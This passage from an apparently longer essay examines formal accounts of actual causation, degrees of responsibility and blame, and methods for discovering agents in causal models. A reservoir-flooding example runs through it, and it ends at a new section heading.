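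Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude from such cases that to argue that one candidate cause preempted another, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. Lawyers already use such variables when they point to the side on which the bullet entered to show which of two gunmen killed the victim.

For the reservoir, we can add variables for whose water arrived:

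- AW is 1 (Ana's water reaches the field) if she opens her gate.
- BW is 1 (Ben's water reaches the field) if he opens his gate and, where there is a float, Ana's water has not got there first.
- F is 1 if AW or BW is 1.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls a richer model a conservative extension of a simpler one if the two always agree on each of the simpler model's variables, however we set that model's other variables. He proves that they then agree on every counterfactual about those variables. The water models with and without the float are both conservative extensions of the coarse model. The coarse model is therefore right about what would have happened if Ana, Ben or both had stayed at home, but it doesn't show who caused the flood. Even agreement on all counterfactuals, the strictest standard in Pearl's hierarchy, preserves the facts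 that a value about causes depends on only if the model's variables cover how the effect came about.

The same problem appears in causal abstraction. Dropping AW and BW satisfies the commuting condition for every intervention on the gates, and fails it only if we also allow interventions on the water. For example, if only Ben opens his gate and somebody blocks his ditch, the field stays dry, but the coarse model predicts a flood.

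If a farmer wants Ana to pay in the first case, and Ana and Ben to split the bill in the second, then what the farmer values depends on a difference between the cases that the coarse model leaves out.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. The definition applies to a particular model and a particular setting of its background terms. In the modified version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

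1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some other value x′ for X, and some set of variables W (possibly empty), such that if we set X to x′ and hold W at the values it actually had, the outcome does not happen.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X can consist of several variables, in which case each is *part of* a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions, such as a sneeze by someone who has just dropped a lit match. The second condition extends the but-for test by allowing other facts to be held fixed. If W is empty, it is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause.

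In the case with the float, we can hold BW at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0. No water arrives and the field stays dry, so Ana's opening is a cause. The definition allows this odd situation, in which Ben opens his gate but his water doesn't arrive, because his water did not actually arrive. If we set B to 0, Ana's water still floods the field whatever else we hold at its actual value, so Ben's opening alone is not a cause. It is also not part of a cause together with Ana's, because hers is enough alone and the third condition therefore excludes the pair.

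When the streams arrive together, setting A to 0 leaves Ben's water in the field, and setting B to 0 leaves Ana's. The field stays dry only if both are set to 0. Ana's and Ben's openings together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. A farmer who bills everyone whose opening is a cause or part of one gets the result she wants in both cases.

The earlier versions of the definition also allowed W to take values it did not have, so we could suppose that Ben had left his gate shut. They then needed a further condition to stop Ben's opening from counting as a cause when Ana's water came first. They make each opening a full cause when the streams arrive together. Halpern illustrates the difference with an example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die.

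| Amount that is enough to kill the fish | Modified definition | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only the larger polluter is a cause | The smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg |
| 50 kg | The two together are the cause | Each company is a cause |

In the middle row, the verdict under the earlier versions depends on which amounts the modeller lists as possible for the larger company, even though it actually dumped 100. A reduction that removed the intermediate amounts because nobody ever dumps them would therefore change the verdict. The modified definition avoids this problem, but it does not count the smaller polluter as a cause, although the law would typically treat that company as a contributor.

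### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees to the original 2001 definition. If an act is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we have to change before the outcome depends on the act.

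Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was actually 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0. Each of the six winning voters then has responsibility 1, and the five losing voters have 0. When Ana's and Ben's streams arrive together, Ana and Ben each have responsibility 1/2.

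These degrees of responsibility add up to 6 after the close vote and to 11/6 after the unanimous one, so they can't be used directly as shares of damages. If the voters had decided to flood a field and the farmer charged each one the damage multiplied by their responsibility, she would collect six times her loss in the first case and almost twice her loss in the second.

The original definition is sensitive to options that nobody chose, and so are degrees of responsibility based on it. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If they are the only candidates, B's two voters are not causes of A's victory. If a third candidate, C, is on the ballot but receives no votes, B's voters are causes. Had eight of A's voters switched to C, A would have had 9 votes and C 8, and a B voter who then moved to C would have forced a tie. That voter's responsibility for A's victory is therefore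 1/9. The modified definition does not have this problem.

In cases of preemption, a person's degree of responsibility can also depend on which imagined situations the modeller allows. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 for the broken bottle and Billy 0. But if we may hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0 while Suzy does not throw, we have changed no other variable, and Suzy's responsibility is 1. To get 1/2, we have to rule out the situation where Billy throws and misses, because he never misses, and suppose instead that he doesn't throw. Chockler and Halpern mention a version of the definition that excludes such settings, but a modeller who uses it must decide which situations are reasonable.

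### Blame depends on beliefs

Suppose ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle has the live ones. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, even though all ten had the same information when they fired.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the average responsibility their act would have across the situations they considered possible beforehand, weighted by how probable they thought each one was. Each marksman's blame is therefore 1/10. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may have responsibility 1 but little blame if the doctor did not know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that courts may be more interested in what the doctor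 should have known. We can then use the same formula with the probabilities the doctor should have assigned in place of the doctor's own.

Suppose Ana thinks that Ben opens his gate on one evening in ten, and knows that the streams would arrive together. Her blame for opening hers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. If somebody had convinced her that her gate had only a 1 per cent chance of leading to the field and otherwise emptied into the river, her blame would be about 0.01, even though the water, the gates and the actual causes would be the same.

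Blame averages over beliefs, but it still depends on counterfactuals that experiments leave open. Someone who pulls the reversing lever, and knows what kind it is, has blame 1/2 for a flood, because half the time the valve has settled shut and the pull causes the flood. With the loose lever the blame is 0, although the two levers give the same results in every experiment.

A model that supports judgments of blame must therefore represent what Ana believed when she acted. Her beliefs cover both the state of the world and how it works, so they form a world model with its own variables. An agent that has switched from modeling gates and ditches to modeling particles must still represent Ana's model of gates and ditches, and relate her variables to its own. If her beliefs on the night of the flood leave no trace a year later, a reduction based on prediction discards them.

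Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left a person's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions, though both seem necessary for moral judgment. In their example, President Truman clearly bore some responsibility for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to decide whether his act was reprehensible, we also need to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

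### Same equations, different verdicts

An assassin has poison ready but decides not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

The bodyguard story has the same equations as one in which a forest burns after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. The forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and the victim survives if the assassin withholds the poison or the bodyguard adds the antidote. Both conditions hold in each story, so any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must give the antidote the same status as the match. The antidote and the match are both causes under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, and both parts of causes under the modified definition. Halpern finds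 it less unreasonable to call the antidote part of a cause, since the victim would have died if the assassin had acted and the bodyguard had not, but he accepts that intuitions may differ.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism and show that it also arises for preemption. In their example, two bodyguards want to look like heroes. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second waits until the antidote is in before adding the poison. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, just as Ana's opening counted once we held Ben's water fixed. But without the antidote there would have been no poison, and most people judge that the antidote did not save anyone.

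Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. A world is an assignment of values to the model's variables, and the ranking may leave two worlds incomparable. For something to count as a cause, the imagined world in which the outcome does not occur must be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock build on Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), where he concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations" and so combined the definition of actual causation with a theory of defaults.

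The imagined world for the fire has no lightning and no match. It is more normal than the actual world, so the match still counts as a cause. In the imagined world for the antidote, the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard adds nothing. This world is less normal than the actual one in that people do not usually poison coffee, but more normal in that they do not usually add antidotes. The two worlds are therefore incomparable in normality, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

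The ranking can also grade causes. Suppose a man usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one evening heavy traffic delays him until 6:10. He would have been on time if the traffic had been normal or if he had left at 5:20. People blame the traffic, because a world with ordinary traffic is more normal than one in which he leaves early.

Normality in this sense covers rules as well as frequencies. Suppose a field floods only if both gates are open, Ana's job is to open hers every evening, and Ben's employer has forbidden him to touch his. Both openings pass the but-for test. Undoing Ben's makes the world more normal, but undoing Ana's makes it less normal, because she neglects her job while Ben still breaks the ban. So only Ben's opening counts as a cause. If their instructions and habits were swapped, only Ana's would count, although the water would flow exactly as before. Halpern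 and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a policy or if they thought it morally wrong.

People who agree on all the equations can still disagree about omissions. When a neighbour fails to water a holidaymaker's flowers in hot weather and they die, some philosophers deny that the omission is a cause, some accept it as a full cause, and others give it a secondary status. Still others say its status depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce all four positions by changing the ranking, so their framework is good at describing such disagreements but does not settle them.

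### Whether better variables would be enough

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer used the antidote and similar cases to argue that causation does not need normality. Halpern reports their argument and agrees that a better model handles the antidote. This model adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, so that the victim survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it. Since there was no poison to neutralise, the antidote no longer counts as a cause, for the same reason that Ben's opening didn't.

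Halpern nevertheless keeps normality, partly because people seem to use it and partly because it helps in other cases. Suppose a Republican wins easily while Jack and Jill stay at home. Jack is a Republican who knows his vote isn't needed, and Jill is a Democrat who is disgusted with the process. In a simple model, the 2005 definition counts both abstentions as causes of the victory. It would be highly abnormal for Jack to vote Democrat, but not for Jill, so with a normality ranking only Jill's abstention counts. Halpern also notes that no theorem guarantees that extra variables can always replace a ranking.

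A more serious difficulty for Blanchard and Schaffer is that adding a variable can remove a cause that we want to keep. In the forest fire, we can add a variable for "a match falls and there is no lightning", and let the forest burn if there is lightning or if this variable is 1. The new model makes the same predictions about lightning, matches and fire, but in it the lightning alone is the cause and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern's 2015 paper describes this model and defends the result, on the ground that somebody who adds only this variable cares only about whether the fire was due to lightning. But an arsonist's lawyer could add the same variable to argue that the match was not a cause. To exclude this variable while allowing the one for neutralised poison, we need a rule about which variables are legitimate.

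An example from the philosopher Brad Weslake, which Halpern discusses, makes it doubtful that we should require the new variable to correspond to a physical process, as the neutralising of poison does. A lamp has three switches, each of which can be in position −1, 0 or 1. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. In one story, the lamp lights if at least two switches match, so A seems irrelevant. In the other, it lights if at least one position has no switch in it, so A seems to matter because it helps to leave position 0 empty. But both stories have the same equation, because three switches leave at least one of three positions empty exactly when at least two of them match.

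We can distinguish the stories by adding either three variables for "at least two switches are at position i" or three for "no switch is at position i". In the second model, if we hold "no switch is at 1" at its actual value of 0 and move A to 0, the lamp goes out, so A's position is a cause there but not in the first model. Halpern calls the added variables structuring variables and says they can be meaningful even if nothing physical corresponds to them. If so, even complete knowledge of the lamp does not determine which set to use.

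Adding variables can also change the verdict repeatedly. For the 2005 definition, Halpern constructs an infinite series of models, each a conservative extension of the last, in which A = 1 alternates between not being a cause of B = 1 and being one. In the first model, A and B are both 1 and unrelated. The second adds a variable X, also 1, and a rule that B would be 0 if A and X were both 0. The two models agree about A and B as long as no one intervenes on X, but setting X to 0 makes B depend on A, so A becomes a cause. The third model adds a variable that cancels the effect of the second, and so on. A normality ranking prevents the alternation, because X = 0 is abnormal. Under suitable assumptions about normality, a new variable can then turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later variable can turn it back.

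The modified definition blocks this construction, since it does not let us set X to a value it never had. But it is also sensitive to the choice of variables. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks then rejoin. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, the flip does not count as a cause of the train's arrival. If the model has a separate variable for each track, we can hold "the train takes the left track" at its actual value of 0 and undo the flip. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern again appeals to normality to reject this imagined world.

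An agent that refines its model could therefore send the bill to someone else without changing any of its beliefs about the gates and the field. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a test for such cases. If the verdict eventually stops changing as we add variables, we have a strong reason to accept it. If it keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly object to any single model in the series. They also suspect that a new variable matters only when it changes the pattern of causal paths, as the float did by connecting Ana's water to Ben's. In their 2011 paper, they leave the exact conditions for stability to future research, and Halpern's result about normality is a partial answer.

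### What a target for blame has to contain

The table lists pairs of cases that people judge differently, together with what a reduced model would need in order to separate them.

| Cases | What they have in common | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's water came first, or both streams came together | Every counterfactual about the gates and the field | Variables for whose water arrived |
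| The marksman with live bullets knew it, or did not | The equations and the actual causes | What he believed when he fired |
| An overdetermined fire, or a needless antidote | The equations and the actual values | A ranking of normality, or a variable for neutralised poison |
| Ben broke a ban, or Ana did | The behaviour of the water | The rules that applied to each of them |

A target that stored only the verdict, such as "Ana caused the flood", could be smaller, but the verdict depends on the definition of actual causation, which researchers still dispute. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticises a rival definition by Andreas and Günther that depends on how the equations are written. Adding the empty phrase "C or not C" to every equation makes every variable count as a descendant of C, which changes what the definition requires. Such dependence on notation would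 be a serious defect in a canonical target. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes another definition, which also covers models with irreducible chance. Under this definition, one event causes another if the second depends on the first in some structural simplification of the true model.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the modified definition to other accounts of counterfactuals. To show that one event caused another, we may hold a fact fixed only if it belongs to a chosen set of statements. This set plays much the same role as the set of allowed interventions. For the reservoir, it must include "Ben's water did not reach the field", or Ana's act will not count as a cause. An agent is therefore safer keeping the equations, the values of the variables on the night and the beliefs of the people involved, and applying a definition later. This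 takes more memory than keeping only a verdict, and the agent must decide in advance how much detail to record about the route from act to outcome.

### Norms in a value-neutral target

A canonical target is supposed to depend on the world's behaviour and not on anyone's values, so a ranking that includes moral rules seems clearly to violate this requirement. Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the objection that norms make causation subjective and value-laden, and reply that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity." They argue that once we have chosen the variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations for them, which we can test by intervening. Judgments of actual causation have the more specialised purpose of assigning responsibility after the event, so Halpern and Hitchcock see nothing wrong with letting norms influence these judgments. They add that a ranking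 need not be moral. For example, its default could be a system's initial state, or the way the system develops if undisturbed.

This suggests that the target of a translation could contain the equations and the facts, and the ranking could belong to the values that the agent translates. A farmer who considers Ben's ban important and a neighbour who considers it absurd could then share a target and disagree only about the ranking. However, the target must distinguish any worlds that one of them might rank differently. These include worlds that break the equations, such as the one in which Ben opens his gate, Ana doesn't, and his water fails to arrive. A transducer has no state for such a world, because no series of actions leads to it.

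This neutrality is also limited, because somebody still has to choose the variables. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a traffic accident in which an engineer blames the road's design, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each could be right in a model with suitable variables. A target that is neutral between them has to include all these variables and probably many more.

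Facts *about* norms raise no special problem, because people with opposite values can agree on them. They can agree that a notice on Ben's gate forbids him to open it, that Ben could read the notice, and on how often people ignore such notices. But these facts do not determine whether the rule or the custom should set the ranking when the two conflict, and Halpern and Hitchcock leave that question to further research and debate.

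The farmer may never have answered that question herself. If her old model only had a variable for "caused the flood" that she filled in by judgment, the agent has to infer her ranking from her past verdicts. Suppose that whenever she blamed Ben for a flood, he had broken a rule that everyone else obeyed. Her verdicts then fit a ranking by rules and a ranking by custom equally well, but the two rankings will give different verdicts when Ben breaks a rule that everyone ignores.

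## Finding the agents in a world model

So far, every rule for sending the farmer's bill has relied on a model that lists Ana and Ben. A new model that describes the reservoir as moving particles may have no variable for either of them. It could predict the position of every hand and lever without showing which moving parts can deserve a bill. The farmer's billing system therefore has to find the agents in its new model before it can apply any theory of blame.

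*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

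### Rules as variables

The test requires changing how actions affect the world, not just which action is taken. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines the ordinary variable from its direct causes.

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice D, its position X, and U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule for D, the floor's slipperiness (*p*) for X, and the cheese's usual place (*q*) for U.

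The two kinds of variable differ in whether the mouse can adapt to an intervention on them. If the mouse plays many rounds and can adapt only between rounds, a mechanism intervention is a soft intervention that lasts for every round, such as salting the ice, so the mouse has time to learn about it. An ordinary intervention, such as lifting the mouse onto the left square, happens in a single round after the mouse can no longer adapt.

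### The discovery procedure

The first step is to draw a graph of all the variables, including the mechanisms. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, an experimenter intervenes to hold all the others fixed, then changes the first. If the probabilities of the second change, there is an arrow. The table shows what happens to the mouse's decision rule when *p* and *q* change.

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | The mouse chooses |
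|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

Changing either number alone reverses the choice, so the mechanisms of X and U both have arrows to the mechanism of D.

The mouse reacts to the ice and to the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. To detect this, the experimenter repeats the tests with some of the ordinary links cut:

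1. Make U ignore X, for example by handing out cheese on a coin flip wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse stops reacting to *p*, so its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.
2. Try the same with U. Nothing in the model depends on U, so there is no link to cut, and the mouse goes on reacting to *q*.
3. Make X ignore D, for example by carrying the mouse to a random side. The mouse stops reacting to *q* as well, so it had been reacting because of what its choice would bring about.

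Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if it remains after the kind of cut made in the first two steps but disappears after the kind made in the third. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here only the arrow from U's mechanism to D's is terminal, so the procedure finds one agent, which decides D in order to affect U.

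The same reasoning can expose a mistake in a model without a real experiment. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues discussed content recommenders that might push users toward extreme opinions because extreme users click more predictably. They proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their diagram, no path from the recommendation to the reward passed through the user's changed opinions, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change them.

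Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. If the designers fitted the user model to records of past clicks, then a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the policy the system learns. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which is evidence that the influence is not accidental. Everitt and colleagues probably had another source of predictions in mind, but their diagram is the same in both cases, and only the arrows between mechanisms distinguish them.

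### When the procedure is right

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and owners under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with causal paths from the decisions to the utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
- After any mechanism intervention, every agent makes the best choice in every situation, given what the others do.
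- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policies for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- Mechanism interventions can make a variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

No human satisfies the second assumption exactly. The proof uses the fourth to exclude false positives. If something other than a decision reacted to its own later effects as the mouse does, the procedure would label it a decision too. Under weaker conditions, roughly that some available change matters enough to shift the agent's policy, the procedure still detects the decision but may also label other things as decisions.

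### Ben and a machine that imitates him

Suppose Ben opens his gate whenever a bell rings, because the water drives his mill. Some of the water also floods the farmer's field. In another possible history, the mill's owner has installed a machine that opens the gate whenever the bell rings. The billing system can ring the bell, leave it silent or lock the gate, and it observes only the gate and the water. Ben and the machine respond identically to every sequence of these actions, so the two histories belong to the same state of the epsilon-transducer.

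Now suppose somebody diverts the channel away from the mill and makes this known at the gate. Ben stops opening the gate, but the machine keeps opening it. Ben is therefore an agent and the machine is not. The transducer with its original inputs has discarded this difference.

Adding "divert the channel" to the inputs would separate the histories, since adding interventions can only split states. The definition therefore requires a longer list of interventions, including changes to the rules that connect actions to outcomes, but not a new kind of reduced model.

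These tests also give some evidence of intentions, which Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame leaves out. Suppose somebody instead builds a bank that keeps the field dry but leaves the mill running. If Ben carries on as before, the flood was a side effect. If he loses interest in the gate, he was probably trying to flood the field. He caused the same flood in either case, but a farmer might want different compensation depending on whether he intended it.

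### Where the system ends

A thermostat keeps a room warm, but if somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it on in the cold. By itself it is not an agent. Its designers, however, would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its creation process* as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. (A language model may be closer to the human case, since it can react to news of a change in its prompt without further training.)

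This partly helps decide whom to bill. If the machine floods the field, its creation process leads to the mill owner who installed it, and he seems reasonable to bill. But the definition does not specify how much of the past to include. Ben may open the gate out of habit and need a week to notice that his mill has stopped. He would then behave like the machine over a single evening but like an agent over a month.

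The result also depends on which variables the model includes. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its reading is then correct or incorrect.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
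| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a means in the first model, a decision in the second and a goal in the third. Each description is reasonable, but a billing system that searched for "the decision" would identify the designer's drawing in one model and the finished thermometer in another.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) add that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw the cheese's location either as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees or as a mechanism that the mouse's policy adapts to. The procedure finds an agent only in the second version, although MacDermott and colleagues consider the two essentially the same causal model.

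Some of the necessary interventions may also be impossible. The fifth assumption includes a change that makes opening the gate *drain* the field, which no engineer could arrange. Telling Ben about an imaginary change is easier, but he may not believe it, or he may leave the gate alone because he now suspects that someone is watching him, not because the water is diverted. A few successful tests aren't conclusive, because a machine with a sensor in the channel would pass the first test without adapting to any other change.

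The billing system could instead divert the channel inside its own world model and see what the simulated Ben does. This leaves the real channel undisturbed, but the answer is only as accurate as the model. If nobody has ever diverted the real channel, the records are equally consistent with Ben adapting to the change and with him not adapting. A passive learner faces the same limit with any other interventional question.

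### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

Another approach looks inside the candidate instead of using these interventions. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) consider machines whose internal state changes with each input and determines the output. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the world's state is hidden and the solver tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

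We interpret a machine as solving such a problem by assigning each of its internal states a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of an imagined world. The interpretation is consistent if, after each input that the imagined world allows, the machine's new state is assigned the belief that Bayes' rule gives, and if the machine's output is always the best action for its current belief. In the worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the world is in the first of two states. The machine outputs one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher, which is the known optimal policy for that problem.

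Only the machine's internal rules matter here, not its real environment or how it was created, as Biehl and Virgo point out when they contrast their approach with that of Kenton and colleagues. The beliefs also need not be true. This is attractive for judging blame, which depends on what Ben believed when he opened the gate, even if he was wrong.

But consistent interpretations are very easy to find. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world whose hidden state always equals the machine's internal state, whatever the machine does. The reward is 1 when the output is the one the machine actually produces in that state, and 0 otherwise. The machine then has perfectly accurate beliefs about this world and always acts optimally in it. A thermostat and the machine at Ben's gate both qualify, but Ben probably does not under any natural interpretation, because the definition requires exact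 Bayesian updating, which people rarely manage.

Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a machine paired with an interpretation, so they don't claim that every thermostat has one true set of beliefs. To translate values, however, somebody must choose an interpretation, and the machine's behaviour doesn't determine which one.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They take a candidate decision and a candidate goal, and for each level of success they find the most random policy that reaches it. The score is how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than uniform guessing does.

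Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and moves toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80 per cent. The average natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

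The method works in ordinary causal models and does not need labelled mechanisms. But it uses only what a system does in its usual circumstances, so Ben and the machine that imitates him get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

The score also falls when a goal is easy to reach. In a test on a small grid, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for its true goal when the target was one square and 16.8 when it was three, because more policies did well with the larger target. Flooding a field by opening a gate is easy, so even a determined saboteur would get a low score for it. Any deterministic device gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to produce its own outputs. Similarly, it gets a perfect interpretation if the imagined world is a copy of the device itself.

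### Whether agency is relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on choices is unavoidable. It starts from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Applying each condition requires a further commitment, and together these commitments form a reference frame.

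The boundary around a person with a walking stick may include the stick or leave it out, an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr. For the source of action, they rely on a remark by Kenton and colleagues that the result depends on the chosen variables. Goals are also open to interpretation, since we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as *wanting* 20 degrees, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. Adaptation depends on what we count as a change. A policy that responds differently to different inputs adapts if we count changes in its output, but not if we count only changes in the table that maps inputs to outputs.

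These examples are good evidence that agency depends on such choices. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Once we decide that Ben's hand is part of Ben and that diverting the channel is a change to test, the world determines whether he would stop opening the gate. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, a proof, and how to choose a frame to later work.

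Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Tests can rule out some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with other food, but only goals that somebody has thought to consider.

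They also argue that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations may be responsible, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a network's goal can't be identified from its internals. If they are right, though, a billing system cannot find Ben in a new model by searching for the parts that represented his goals in the old one.

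A description that is relative to one frame may still be translatable into another. Two physicists who measure a train's speed from different moving platforms get different numbers, but each can convert the other's figure because they know how the platforms move. Agents could translate in the same way if they had a rule for converting between frames, but no such rule can be stated until frames are formally defined.

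### Matching agents between two models

If the old and new models have the same variables under different names and predict the same effects for every intervention, including interventions on mechanisms, the discovery procedure gives the same graph for both. Their agents then correspond one to one, though there may be more than one way to match them. If Ana and Ben have identical gates, fields and habits, exchanging them leaves the graph unchanged, and the billing system needs some other fact to identify which of them is Ana.

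A replacement model usually has different variables, which can change even the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic" that estimates the reward for each action. In a detailed model, the procedure finds two agents, an actor that tries to follow the advice and a critic that tries to make the advice accurate. In a coarser model with fewer variables, it finds one agent, which tries to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate descriptions of the same system.

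The procedure can also merge agents when its assumptions fail. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to a cooperative and care only about its profits. Their decisions then lead to a shared utility, so the procedure assigns both to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues found the same error in a model of a human and a robot with a common goal. The two decisions remain separate in the graph, so the billing system could still identify which opening caused the flood, but it would bill the merged agent instead of Ana or Ben individually.

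The procedure can even miss an agent entirely. Suppose Ana's choices affect Ben's income but not her own, while Ben's choices affect both incomes. Ana may still gain from being known to follow a certain policy, because Ben takes her policy into account when he chooses his own. But no causal path leads from her choice to her income, so the procedure classifies both as chance events and finds only Ben. It could likewise miss someone who gets others to open gates through a fearsome reputation.

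Causal abstraction could help relate models at different levels, since it specifies which groups of detailed variables make up each coarse one. The map between models would also have to match interventions on mechanisms, so that "divert the channel" has a counterpart in the new model. Kenton and colleagues leave largely to future work the question of how agents change when variables drop out of a model.

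In the meantime, the billing system can start with the old model, which shows what Ben could see and do. If it can locate those observations and actions in the new model, the agent model of Baltieri and colleagues gives Ben a smallest set of predictive states, and there is only one way to match these states between the two models. The system can then check that a candidate for Ben in the new model would stop opening the gate in the same circumstances as the old Ben. Several candidates may pass, such as Ben alone, Ben with the long pole he uses to reach the lever, or Ben together with the employer who gives him orders. Including the pole doesn't change the bill, but including the employer does, so the farmer has to say whether her old value was about the person at the gate or whoever sent him.

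## Whether causation depends on an agent's point of view

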